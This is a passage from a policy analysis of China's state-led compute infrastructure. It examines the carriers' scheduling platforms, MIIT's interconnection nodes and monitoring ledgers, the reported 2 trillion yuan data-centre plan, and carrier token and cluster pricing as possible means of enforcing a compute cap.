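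Zhang was talking about which jobs can tolerate delay, not which deserve more compute. When there is spare capacity, the difference hardly matters, because a training job that waits an hour still gets done. Under a tight cap, jobs that can wait might keep waiting, and AI developers would get only what more urgent users left.

### China Mobile and China Unicom

China Mobile's equivalent of Xirang is the Computing Network Brain (算网大脑), which the company reports it has fully deployed across national-level, hub-level and regional-level computing platforms. These levels seem more likely to be tiers of the company's own network than of the state's, because in the state's network a state laboratory runs the national test platform for monitoring and scheduling, and the operators of the regional platforms vary by province.

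China Mobile's newer platform in Hubei, Lingban, links 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction, and brings in idle machines from outside owners. Zhang Huawei, the product manager quoted earlier, told Wang and Wu that tasks should go to machines according to urgency, budget and the chips they need. If budget is a criterion, a customer who pays more may get a better place, which is normal in a market but which a ministry running a cap might not want.

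China Unicom's scheduling platform, Xingluo, can't be compared closely with Xirang because there is no known public account of its scheduling rules. CAICT instead presents another China Unicom system, CubeAI, which manages different kinds of chips together and sends AI requests to a suitable site. It does this partly by giving several sites the same network address and letting the network choose a route. CAICT credits CubeAI with more than 30 million yuan of economic benefit, which is small for a company of China Unicom's size.

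Engineers at China Unicom's digital subsidiary have also published a scheduling method with colleagues at CAICT (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *基于动态时延感知的广域分布式算力调度技术研究*). It measures delay on the backbone network every 30 seconds and moves jobs when it detects a fault. It is designed for speed and reliability, and would need an extra rule to favour one customer over another.

The three systems developed separately. CAICT describes the carriers' networks as "strips" and the local governments' platforms as "blocks", because each connected its own resources but used different interfaces. A developer who had used up its share on Xirang could have received another on the Computing Network Brain, unless the two carriers compared records.

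### The state's nodes

MIIT's interconnection plan is meant to connect the separate industry and regional platforms. Its three-level "1+M+N" design consists of one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. All are supposed to use the same identifiers, technical standards and trading rules.

The national node already exists. It assigns identifiers, monitors the system and publishes market information. CAICT led the research on the architecture and reports the node's figures, so it is probably closely involved in running the node, but it doesn't name the operator in its report. Nothing published suggests that a carrier runs it.

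The carriers are much more prominent at the regional level. On 28 August 2026, MIIT chose 17 provinces, regions and municipalities for regional nodes. The local branches of all three carriers are responsible for the node in Gansu, as An (2026) reported in *甘肃获批建设国家算力互联互通区域节点*. This is a big role because Gansu's computing hub has more than 215 EFLOPS, nearly 10% of the country's compute by the province's own count. In Guizhou, the three carriers will operate the node with the provincial power grid, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026).

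Other provinces have given local bodies a larger role. Li and Wu (2026) reported in *福建入选国家算力互联互通区域节点* that Fujian's node belongs to China Telecom, China Mobile and the provincial data group, with China Unicom in a supporting team. Shaanxi named its provincial data group, its industry department, China Telecom and a local data company, according to Liu (2026) in *陕西入选国家算力互联互通区域节点*. There is no single national model for who runs a node, and China Telecom is the only carrier with a role in all four provinces.

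MIIT's construction plan divides each regional node into market services and regulation, so a carrier that ran a node wouldn't control all of the node's records. Companies build the front-end service centre and the systems for aggregating and searching compute. The provincial communications administration, MIIT's local arm, builds the identifier and monitoring systems. If a cap were based on these systems, the ministry's branches would hold the register while the carriers ran the marketplace.

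A company that wants to resell or schedule other owners' compute through a node must register at the node's service centre to qualify. In Gansu, a private cloud company would apparently have to register on a system run by three competitors. It could still sell its own compute directly, so the requirement matters only for business that goes through the node. It would matter much more if a cap required every sale to go through the node.

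The industry nodes are open to a wider range of companies. Shanghai's call for applications, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), asked that the builder have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan and that the operator generally hold the relevant telecom licence, but it did not require either to be a carrier. In November, MIIT selected 38 industry nodes from 245 applicant groups containing more than 400 companies (Zhu and Li, 2026, *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*).

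One of the winners, led by China Southern Power Grid, will serve the electricity industry. China Telecom contributes its scheduling platform and optical network, and the State Power Investment Corporation supplies clean power. Another belongs to Range Technology, a private data-centre company, and will serve makers of AI phones and other smart devices. A third, run by Xiong'an Cloud Network Technology, already connects more than 30,000 PFLOPS in 54 pools across 20 provinces and has handled over 900 million yuan of transactions, as Mi (2026) reported in *河北3个行业节点入选*. The carriers therefore have competition as operators of the new system, including from private firms.

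Much of the system is late or barely on schedule. The interconnection plan's 2026 targets include finishing the national, regional and industry platforms, but the electricity node isn't expected to be complete until 2027. As of mid-October, the central government still hadn't issued detailed operating rules for the regional nodes, according to Dai and colleagues. The 2028 target for nationwide interconnection leaves some time to catch up, but the nodes would probably still be unfinished if a cap took effect in 2027.

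### The national monitoring systems

Monitoring is more advanced than scheduling. By June 2026, the test platform at the state-run Pengcheng Laboratory was tracking 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 72% of national AI compute. The platform covers the ten data-centre clusters in the eight national hubs and some sites elsewhere. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that it provides data on the distribution, workload and utilisation of compute.

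This is nearly twelve times the capacity that had identifiers on MIIT's national platform six months earlier. The figures aren't fully comparable, but the difference in dates can't explain most of the gap. The laboratory can evidently see a great deal of compute that owners haven't put up for scheduling, some of which companies probably use themselves.

The same 1,370 EFLOPS would be only 63% of MIIT's national total for the end of June, so the system will have to grow quickly to keep its coverage.

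MIIT is building a separate monitoring system whose stated aim is very close to what a cap would need. A January 2026 notice called for a single national "ledger" (一本账) of compute resources, according to *工信部全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (China Electronics News, 2026). All 31 provincial-level regions and "key compute firms" are supposed to supply resource data automatically by the end of 2026. The notice also calls for checks on data quality, but the published summaries don't name the key firms or mention penalties for not taking part.

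The data goes through the China Computing Power Platform, which is also a sales channel. In June, CAICT announced that the three carriers' token products were on offer there, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The platform may therefore collect data on the carriers' competitors while advertising the carriers' services. This needn't be improper, since other companies may list products too, but a private developer might want these functions separated before the platform also administered a cap.

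### Could the records serve as the ledger of a cap?

China has several partial ledgers, kept by different organizations. The table also includes the government's energy inspections as an example of compulsory checks.

| Record | Keeper | What it measures | Is taking part compulsory? | Does it cover private in-house compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute identifiers | National node and provincial communications administrations | Machines and their state | No known general duty | Not the target, which is public compute |
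| Test monitoring platform | Pengcheng Laboratory | Capacity, workload and utilisation | Not clear | Probably some |
| MIIT's automated monitoring | Provinces and key firms, through the China Computing Power Platform | Mainly resources | Ordered by a ministry notice, penalties unknown | Depends on who the key firms are |
| Platform bills | Each carrier or other seller | Card-hours or tokens per customer | A normal part of buying | No |
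| Energy inspections | MIIT and local industry authorities | Electricity and equipment efficiency | Yes | Yes, at large sites |

How useful these records would be depends on what the cap limited. If it limited the number or total speed of machines, a capacity register would be very useful. The identifiers could also fix the possible double counting in the carriers' totals, because each server should have only one identifier.

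If the cap limited total operations, the authority would need records of each developer's use, and the state's systems don't seem to have them in one place. A data centre's utilisation figure can show that its chips are busy without showing whose job is running. Sellers' bills identify customers, but each seller has only its own bills. MIIT's nodes are designed to pass information on transactions and applications up to the national node, and that information could eventually fill part of the gap.

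Some private firms would rather keep that information spread out. Fang Lei, of the private compute company DataCanvas (九章云极), told China Securities Journal (2026) that users, not suppliers, should combine compute from different sources, because users care most about the cost. A developer might buy from DataCanvas and two other clouds and divide the work with its own software, so no seller would see its total use. To enforce a share, the authority would have to give each developer a single identity and add up its purchases across sellers. CAICT's design gives IDs to machines and jobs but describes no national ID for developers.

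Voluntary registration would be an even bigger weakness. Owners list their machines now because they want customers. Under a tight cap, compute would be scarce, and an owner with a full data centre would gain little from listing its machines. Registering might also hurt the owner, since registered compute would be easier to count and ration. Registration would therefore have to become compulsory when owners had the most reason to avoid it.

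Beijing can require private data centres to admit energy inspectors. MIIT's 2026 energy inspections include compute facilities, and the ministry wants them to cover all such companies in 2026 and 2027, as China Electronics News also reported. Shanghai's inspection list, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), includes data centres run by the private company GDS and an AI computing centre belonging to Tencent.

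These inspections target large sites. One part of Shanghai's programme, set out in *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), applies to facilities with more than 800 standard racks. At 2.5 kW each, that is 2 MW, enough for about 1,600 H100s before allowing for cooling. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require states to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s. Inspectors also measure electricity rather than computation, although they can use the reading to calculate an upper limit on the computation done if they know the chip type.

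The carriers' records would miss the compute used at Tencent's centre, for example. Dowson Tong, the head of the company's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that Tencent has been short of compute and that the answer is to make better use of its own. When Tencent trains a model at the centre, no carrier bills it for card-hours. An inspector can already enter the building, but to count that training against a cap, Beijing would have to make Tencent report its use and then find a way to check the figures.

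## The reported 2 trillion yuan plan for a national AI data-centre network

The carriers would run far more of China's AI compute under a plan that came to light on 9 June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres across the country. Under the draft, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres. No Chinese authority is known to have published the plan or confirmed that state firms would have this role.

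### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. More than one described the NDRC's drafting work and the aim of buying at least 80% of the technology, such as AI chips, from domestic suppliers, but only one said that the carriers would operate most of the data centres and make sure they were connected. The people also said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two carriers didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

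Most of the money would come from government debt, including bonds that run for more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. The total excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent on their own data centres. Work on the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, nearly five times what the three carriers together plan to spend on computing in 2026. The carriers couldn't pay for such a network from their current budgets, so how it is funded would matter as much as who operates it.

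Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the same total and time frame in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. They projected that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That projection presumably included private money, which Bloomberg's figure mostly doesn't, so the two figures could describe different things. But Bloomberg's sources could have been repeating the old estimate.

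The reported plan also gives 2028 as the date for connecting the facilities. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* had already set that date for basic nationwide interconnection of public compute, although TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* treats it as a 2030 target brought forward by two years.

Under the reported plan, the carriers would run most of the data centres, a much larger job than the 2025 guidelines set out for them. Those guidelines, as China Securities Journal describes them, called for guiding the carriers to improve the "public transmission channels" between computing hubs and the places that need compute.

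### What the government has adopted since

The official programme closest to Bloomberg's account is the "six networks", a set of infrastructure projects for water, electricity, computing, telecoms, urban underground pipes and logistics. The Communist Party's Politburo endorsed it on 28 April 2026, and the State Council, China's cabinet, took it up in May and July. One of Bloomberg's sources said the data-centre plan was part of this programme. The NDRC estimates that investment in the six networks and related areas will exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, according to Zhu Yanran (2026), *系统推进“六张网”规划建设，国常会再部署*. That estimate covers a single year and much more than computing, so it can't confirm Bloomberg's figure.

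At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi cited an estimate that the computing network alone would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030 (Zhou Yifei, 2026, *“六张网”建设要突出“多网协同、软硬协同、场景协同”*). Jiang said enterprises would do most of the investing, leaving a great deal of room for private capital. His figure and Bloomberg's would be compatible if state-backed spending made up about half the total, but the NDRC hasn't said that it will.

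The carriers are named in an NDRC notice about a meeting on 19 August, which Yicai (2026) published as *国家发改委召开“六张网”重大项目协调调度机制会*. Officials at the meeting studied a "2+3+N" mechanism, made up of the two main grid companies, the three carriers and an unspecified number of computing firms, to coordinate the computing, electricity and telecoms networks. This is the closest the known official texts come to giving the carriers a special role, but the role is modest. The mechanism is meant to speed up major projects, and the notice doesn't say who would operate the data centres or decide who could use them. The computing firms involved could also include private ones.

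In September, the State Council held a meeting on the computing network, as the title of China.com.cn's *国务院常务会议研究算力网建设有关工作* (2026) indicates. On 9 October, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued broad guidelines on "new quality productive forces", meaning growth led by technology. The text, *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), has one clause on building the national computing network but doesn't mention the carriers, the 2 trillion yuan or developers' access to compute.

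The guidelines call for controls on total carbon emissions and a better method of allocating emission quotas, but for compute they call only for efficient supply. Beijing knows how to write a rationing policy, and as of October it wasn't applying one to compute.

In the autumn, the *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), a five-year plan for digital technology, and the National Data Administration's *数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026) both repeated the goal of building the computing network faster. On 26 November, three agencies including MIIT and the NDRC issued a 2030 roadmap for the telecoms network. *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* (Ma, 2026) describes this roadmap as part of the same six-network effort. No comparable published roadmap for the computing network is known.

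| Point | Bloomberg's report | Known official position |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 trillion yuan over five years | Estimate of 4 trillion yuan of direct investment, 2026–2030 |
| Money | Mainly government debt and state funds | Mainly investment by enterprises |
| Operators | Mostly state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom | No operator named; carriers included in a coordination mechanism under study |
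| Domestic technology | At least 80% | No matching quota known |
| Connection | By 2028 | Basic interconnection of public compute by 2028 |
| Access for private developers | Unclear | No rules for dividing scarce compute known |

Chinese state media have treated the report favourably without confirming its details. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) repeats a quote from Bloomberg in which an expert praises the plan, but gives neither the 2 trillion yuan figure nor the claim about the carriers. The article is some evidence that officials didn't mind the coverage, but little evidence of whether the draft survived in the form Bloomberg described.

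### A "decisive role" for the market

On 18 June, nine days after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in the network, while the NDRC and other departments would coordinate the work and provide policy guidance. The English-language *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) applies the statement to the network's "development". The Chinese wording in China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) is narrower and refers to building the network.

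Li also said the government would strengthen monitoring and "market-based scheduling" (市场化调度) between 2026 and 2030. Under the official position, the market would therefore help run the network as well as build it. Li acknowledged that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling compute still needed breakthroughs.

State carriers could in principle operate most of such a network. Chinese policy treats state firms as market participants, and the three carriers compete with each other for customers. An agency could invite bids to run each data centre, and China Telecom could win many of them because it already has the sites, staff and network links.

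The two accounts of the funding are harder to reconcile. If the government borrows most of the money, as Bloomberg reported, a carrier could receive a data centre without bearing its full cost. It could then charge less than a private company that had to buy its own chips, and win customers on price alone. If enterprises do most of the investing, as in the NDRC's version, they would bear more of the risk. But the carriers are enterprises too, so a high share of "enterprise investment" wouldn't show that private firms played a large role.

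Under a compute cap, market-based scheduling would also only move compute from one user to another, because high prices couldn't lead anyone to build more. While the network is growing, high prices do encourage building, and a developer who needs more compute can usually pay for it. Li was talking about a growing network, so her statement is weak evidence of how the NDRC would divide a fixed amount.

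### Who should do the coordinating

Omdia analyst Guang Yang expects the carriers to lead. He told Tomás that the network is meant to match AI jobs with suitable machines and affordable electricity. A job that must be cheap could run at a data centre near wind or solar power, while one that needs a fast answer could run at a small site near the user. This depends on the links between sites, which are the carriers' main business. Yang sees a chance for the carriers to take a central role in a field that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent dominate.

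He also expects capital spending to be a heavy burden on the carriers. To earn some of it back, he says, they should first fill their data centres with work from government-funded areas such as healthcare, transport and smart-city projects. This is a plausible way to build a business, but the public sector would come to rely on the carriers before AI developers did. A private laboratory with enough chips of its own could carry on much as before.

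One good argument for central scheduling doesn't depend on Yang's view of the carriers. Xia Lixue, chief executive of the start-up Infinigence AI (无问芯穹), told China Securities Journal that China's AI computing centres use less than 60% of their capacity on average, while other users can't get enough compute. The centres run more than ten kinds of chip with incompatible software, which makes it hard to move work to idle machines. Xia wants a network that connects and schedules all the centres, so that compute becomes a public resource rather than a scarce commodity.

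A large scheduling system in Zhengzhou, in central China, offers some support. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a local subsidiary of Sugon, told Xinhua that moving work between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised utilisation across the network from less than 50% to full capacity. Cao did not define "full", and his company has an interest in the result, as does Xia's, which sells software for running AI on mixed chips. If they are right, though, central scheduling would be especially valuable under a cap. The scheduler need not be a carrier, since Infinigence and Sugon are already in the business.

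Fang Lei of DataCanvas wants the state to provide the infrastructure and let users combine compute themselves. He says renting a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, while two years ago it could cost more than a million. At the current price, a developer can afford to link machines rented from several sellers. Fang thinks competition between sellers will then improve technology and lower costs. A central scheduler that chose the seller would weaken that competition.

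Fang's argument works better for separate jobs, which a developer can easily send to different clouds, than for large-scale training. He says linked sites can support such training, but CAICT reported in January that this was still in short-distance trials. Under his approach, carriers would no longer choose the machines but would still control the connections.

Tencent's Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng) accepts that scheduling matters when compute is scarce, but he doubts how well anyone can do it. An AI job may need processors at one stage and fast storage at another, and a cluster with several kinds of chip is especially hard to manage as a whole. The data may also be in the south while the free machines are in the north, and moving the data wastes resources. Even inside Tencent, training, everyday model use, data labelling and video processing all have different needs. Tong suggests that firms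 keep raising the utilisation of their own machines.

This is sensible advice for Tencent, which spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025 and would have spent more if it could have obtained the chips. It is less useful to a start-up that owns no machines. Tong's point about complexity is a much stronger objection to a scheduler that tries to direct every job in the country than to a system that gives each firm a total and lets it decide which jobs to run.

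The disagreement is partly about who has the relevant information. The operator of a central platform can see idle machines that a developer would never find. The developer knows which jobs are urgent and what it can afford to pay, and may not want to share this with a competitor that runs the platform. Because both kinds of information matter, a workable network would probably list machines centrally and let users choose among them.

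### What the plan would mean for private developers' access

Bloomberg's report gives no rules for access to the network. It doesn't cover prices, reserved capacity, the order in which customers would be served, or what a developer could do if an operator turned it away. It also says it is unclear how the state network would work alongside private companies' data centres. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told Bloomberg he expected companies in finance, manufacturing, healthcare and logistics to get more affordable and flexible AI capacity, but those companies mostly use AI rather than develop it.

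Official statements about "access" mostly concern investors. At a meeting with private companies on 16 June, the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, promised to open competitive parts of infrastructure fairly to businesses and to improve how private firms take part in major projects. Jiang's July remarks on market entry were also about investment. Being allowed to build a data centre might benefit a private firm a good deal, but it wouldn't guarantee the firm computing time in the state's data centres.

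The existing national marketplace is more relevant to users. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that it has more than 200 service providers and over 10,000 enterprise users. With that many providers, a developer refused by one carrier could try another company. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) says the national platform gives AI developers access on demand. However, on-demand access requires spare compute, so this description doesn't indicate who would have priority in a shortage.

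The plan could also make it harder for private developers to get their own chips. Tong said in June that none of Tencent's chip suppliers had enough capacity to meet demand, and that he hoped for more domestic chips in the second half of the year. A state programme that bought at least 80% of its technology from domestic suppliers would order from many of the same companies. Unless output grew fast enough for both, the state network could take chips that Tencent or a smaller developer would otherwise have bought. Those developers might then have to rent computing capacity from the carriers, even though nobody had given the carriers authority over them.

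### Why an operator doesn't automatically choose the users

Operating a data centre means keeping its power, cooling and machines running. Who gets to use the machines depends on who owns the capacity and what the operating contract says. Suppose a province built a centre with 10,000 AI chips and hired China Telecom to run it. The province could let China Telecom sell all the capacity and choose the customers, or it could reserve 6,000 chips for universities and hospitals and let China Telecom sell the rest. China Telecom would do much the same technical work in both cases, and Bloomberg's word "operate" fits either arrangement.

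MIIT's interconnection nodes already separate the roles of builder, operator and rule-writer. Under Shanghai's notice, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知*, applicants name a node's builder and operator separately, and the operator has to apply trading and scheduling rules written by someone else.

Even so, operators have some discretion in practice. If two customers want the same cluster next week and no rule determines who goes first, the operator's staff may well decide. They also know before anyone else when machines are about to become free. Such decisions matter more when the rules are less detailed, and the known official texts contain almost nothing about priority between developers. The October guidelines call for stronger action against monopolies and unfair competition, but in general terms that don't mention compute.

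Those rules could still come. At an NDRC meeting on 5 November that SASAC also attended, officials called on the departments involved in the six networks to issue supporting policies quickly and draw up a work plan for 2027, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委召开“六张网”重大项目建设总体调度会议* (2026).

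## What the carriers charge for tokens and clusters

A developer can buy compute from a carrier by paying per token to use a finished model or by leasing machines for a period. The carriers have advertised token prices widely since May 2026. Lease prices for large clusters matter much more to a company that trains models, and they are much harder to find.

### The token plans

China Telecom began a nationwide trial of token plans on 17 May, with some plans for individuals and households and more expensive ones for developers and small businesses. The prices below come from Xinhua's *梳理运营商的新增“计费单元”——词元* (2026) and CGTN.

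| China Telecom plan, May 2026 | Yuan per month | Tokens per month | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, lowest | 9.9 | 10 million | 0.99 |
| Personal, middle | 29.9 | 40 million | 0.75 |
| Personal, highest | 49.9 | 80 million | 0.62 |
| Business, lowest | 39.9 | 15 million | 2.66 |
| Business, highest | 299.9 | 150 million | 2.00 |

Sources disagree about the number of tokens in the last row. *Chinese telecom carriers turn AI tokens into mobile-style plans* (Cheng, 2026) and TelecomTV's *More than a token gesture?* both give 250 million, which would lower the price to 1.20 yuan per million. Xinhua, CGTN and TechNode give 150 million. Cheng's *Telecom giants launch AI token services* (2026), published a day after the first article, also gives 150 million but lists it under the 39.9-yuan plan. The smaller number is probably right, but China Telecom is not known to have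 publicly confirmed which is correct.

Businesses pay at least twice as much per token as individuals, possibly because they get better models. Chen Ruihao of CAICT told Xinhua that basic plans may run on lightweight models while expensive ones may include flagship models. He advised customers not to compare plans by unit price alone.

The other two carriers set prices locally. China Unicom's Shanghai branch charges 15 yuan for 6 million tokens, or 2.5 yuan per million, and its business plans start at 198 yuan. China Mobile also charges about 2.5 yuan per million in Shanghai, where it sells 400,000 tokens for 1 yuan through a partnership with Tencent, and in Beijing, where it sells 10 million for 24.99 yuan. In Jiangsu, it charges 2 yuan per million. The founder of a small technology firm in Nanjing told People's Daily (2026), in *词元套餐便利数字生活*, that he pays 40 yuan a month for 20 million tokens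 and finds that enough.

China Mobile's Hubei branch sells calls to a model instead of tokens. In May, its smaller plan offered 18,000 calls for 7.9 yuan on a first purchase, according to 环球网's *盘一盘你的AI账单*. By October, Economic Daily's *词元经济离大众消费还有多远* (2026) gave the monthly price for the same number of calls as 40 yuan, about five times the introductory price. A customer can't compare either price with a token price without knowing how many tokens each call uses.

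The launch went slowly. National Business Daily reporters visited carriers' shops in several cities in May and June (*运营商的“低价”算力套餐，开发者为何直呼用不起*, 2026). A China Unicom employee in Chengdu told them that none of the company's shops there could sell the plans, and a China Telecom employee asked whether they wanted broadband. Industry insiders cited in Sixth Tone's *China’s Top Phone Companies Launch Packages Covering AI Use* said the main buyers were government bodies and state-owned firms.

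### Pricing rules and China Telecom's own unit

China Unicom (2026) announced in August that it had established token pricing rules. It said the rules are compatible with different models, manage "data elements", and integrate connectivity and security. This probably means that China Unicom converts the use of different models to a common scale and can bill data, network and security services together. The announcement gives no rates or formula that a developer could use to predict a bill.

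China Telecom has published more. In November, it introduced the "Tianyi token" (天翼词元), a unit that customers exchange for the use of various models, as Xinhua's *中国电信推出Token经营统一量纲“天翼词元”* (2026) describes. Plans run from 9.9 yuan for 1,000 units to 99 yuan for 12,000, first in six provinces and cities. For GLM5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, 1,000 units buy one of the following:

- 1.25 million input tokens, the text that the customer sends to the model
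- 357,000 output tokens, the text that the model writes
- 5 million cached tokens, which are input that the system has processed before and can reuse cheaply

At the 9.9-yuan rate, GLM5.3 costs 7.92 yuan per million input tokens, 27.7 yuan per million output tokens and 1.98 yuan per million cached tokens. In May, 9.9 yuan bought 10 million tokens. It now buys at most 5 million from GLM5.3, and only if all of them are cached. The May plans may have been based on cheaper models, so this isn't necessarily a price rise, but buyers can't judge an advertised number of tokens without knowing which model it applies to.

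China Telecom sets the exchange rate for each model, and its platform chooses the model unless the customer picks one. This is convenient for an office worker. But if the state ever measured capped shares in such a unit, China Telecom could shrink a developer's share by changing the rate, even if the number of units stayed the same. A neutral body would then have to set or at least audit the rates.

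Other experts worry about how tokens are counted. Ruan Jing, a professor at Capital University of Economics and Business, told Economic Daily that the pricing rules may be public, but the number of tokens a task will use remains a "black box" because each model divides text differently. Li Wei of CAICT said the market lacks metering rules that would let buyers compare sellers. CAICT has begun work on standards for grading tokens and disclosing what goes into their price, and Chen expects this to lead eventually to binding pricing norms.

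### Comparison with cloud firms

Analysts cited by CGTN said the carriers' plans were no cheaper than cloud companies' rates. That seems right overall, though the comparison varies by model. The table converts dollar prices at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Seller and model | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, GLM5.3, 9.9-yuan plan (November) | 7.92 | 27.7 |
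| China Telecom, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pay as you go | 1 | 2 |
| SiliconFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (June) | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| China Telecom, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pay as you go | 12 | 24 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (June) | not given | about 6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max, half-price offer (June) | not given | 18 |

*息壤 API*, an undated listing on a price-comparison site, gives China Telecom's pay-as-you-go rates. Its rates for DeepSeek's small Flash model nearly matched those of the private provider SiliconFlow. Its output price for the large Pro model was four times DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek had cut its price permanently by June, so the listing may predate China Telecom's response to the cut.

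Private sellers' prices don't always fall either. By September, SiliconFlow was charging $0.66 per million output tokens for a newer version of the Flash model, more than double what it charged for the earlier version in June.

Developers who use AI heavily have been the harshest critics of the carriers' plans. One, whom National Business Daily calls Wang Changlin, used 61.73 million tokens in a day on Zhipu's GLM models. He estimated that the same use would cost about 50 yuan a day on a carrier's plan, or 1,000 yuan over 20 working days. His Zhipu subscription cost 149 yuan a month. His estimate works out to about 0.81 yuan per million tokens. At China Unicom's Shanghai price of 2.5 yuan per million, that day's use would have cost about 154 yuan.

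The new unit wouldn't have helped him much. Even if all those tokens had been cached and so charged at the lowest rate, they would have used 12,346 units on GLM5.3, more than the 99-yuan plan's monthly allowance.

The newspaper's own test shows why allowances run out so fast. Typing "hello" (你好) into one carrier's product used about 50,000 tokens, probably because the software sent the model long instructions along with the greeting. At that rate, a 6-million-token plan would run out after 120 greetings. Wang Hongwei of Tongji University estimates that the same allowance covers about 3,000 questions, or about 2,000 tokens each. Both figures could be correct if the first is for an AI agent with many tools and the second is for a simple chatbot.

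Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that carriers don't necessarily compete on the lowest token price, because their strengths are nationwide infrastructure, government-backed clouds and security. A ministry might pay extra for those, but a start-up writing code has less reason to. As long as the start-up can buy directly from DeepSeek or SiliconFlow, the carriers' token prices give them little power over it.

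### What a training cluster costs

The token plans involve very little computation compared with training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 26 billion operations. Using all 150 million tokens of China Telecom's top business plan on this model would take about 3.9×10^18 operations, which an H100 at half its rated speed could do in a little over two hours. About 2,600 such plans would reach 10^22 operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval for a training run.

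Token prices don't reveal the price of machine time either. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能* starts from a rental price of $1.95 an hour for Nvidia's B200 chip and calculates the cost of running DeepSeek's Pro model on it. A million tokens cost $0.20 at 50 tokens per second for each user and $5.69 at 138, because a chip that answers faster can serve fewer people at once. An hour on the same chip therefore yields about 9.8 million tokens at the slower speed and 340,000 at the faster one.

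A developer who wants to train a large model has to lease a cluster. 天翼云, China Telecom's cloud arm, lists "bare metal" (whole servers without a shared software layer) and training jobs separately from its token services. Its promotional page gives a starting price for tokens but none for the training products. No current lease price is publicly known for any of the carriers' 10,000-card clusters, perhaps because large customers negotiate their own contracts.

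Older market prices give a rough idea. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that a server with eight H100s rented in China for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000. The lower price works out at about 12.8 yuan per card-hour:

75,000 ÷ (8 cards × 730 hours) ≈ 12.8 yuan

At that price, the start-up in the earlier example, which needed 64 chips for three days, would pay about 59,000 yuan. Leasing 10,000 cards for a month would cost about 94 million yuan. A training run of 3×10^24 operations, the estimate for DeepSeek's V3, would take about 1.7 million H100-hours at half the chip's peak speed and cost about 22 million yuan, excluding failed experiments, data and staff.

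China Telecom's November tender allows a second check, based on costs. It sets a ceiling of about 4.9 million yuan per server, including related equipment. Over an assumed working life of five years, that is about 82,000 yuan a month before electricity, buildings and staff. Assuming each server holds eight cards, the equipment alone costs 14 yuan per card-hour if the server is leased all the time, or 23 yuan if it is leased 60% of the time. Winning bids may be well below the ceiling.

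These prices are for different chips, so the lowest isn't necessarily the best value. The B200's price of 1.95 dollars an hour, from a 2025 survey of mainly foreign providers, is about 13 yuan. That is close to the H100's price in China, but the B200's rated speed is more than twice as high. A Chinese chip at the same hourly price could be even worse value than the H100 if the developer first had to rewrite software for it.

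The price of a card-hour can also depend on whether the customer will accept delays or interruptions. In *息壤 API*'s listing, China Telecom halves the rates for two of its models between midnight and 8 a.m. and charges about 40% of the normal rate for some batch jobs. In *Research on computing-power tokenization business model and scheduling mechanism for grid enterprises*, 禤, 张 and colleagues propose a more general version for power companies that sell compute. Their formula multiplies a base price by factors that include whether a job can be moved or interrupted, so customers who can wait pay less than those who want their jobs run first.

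### Which prices the state controls

China's Price Law, in force since 1998, recognises three forms of price. Sellers choose a market-set price (市场调节价) themselves, under competition. For a government-guided price (政府指导价), officials set a benchmark and a range around it, and the seller picks a price within that range. For a government-set price (政府定价), officials set the exact price.

China's Price Law lets the market set most prices. It allows government-guided or government-set prices for a few goods vital to the economy and people's livelihoods, a few scarce goods, natural monopolies, important public utilities and important public-welfare services. Central and provincial pricing catalogues list which goods and services officials may price.

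Carriers have been free to set their retail telecom tariffs since 2014, when MIIT and the NDRC removed the remaining controls, and the Telecommunications Regulations now include this principle. MIIT has separately regulated the wholesale prices that carriers charge mobile resellers. No known pricing catalogue lists AI compute, so carriers can also set their own prices for token plans and cluster leases, whether or not these legally count as telecom services. Prices differ between provinces and first purchases are steeply discounted, as one would expect when sellers set their own prices.

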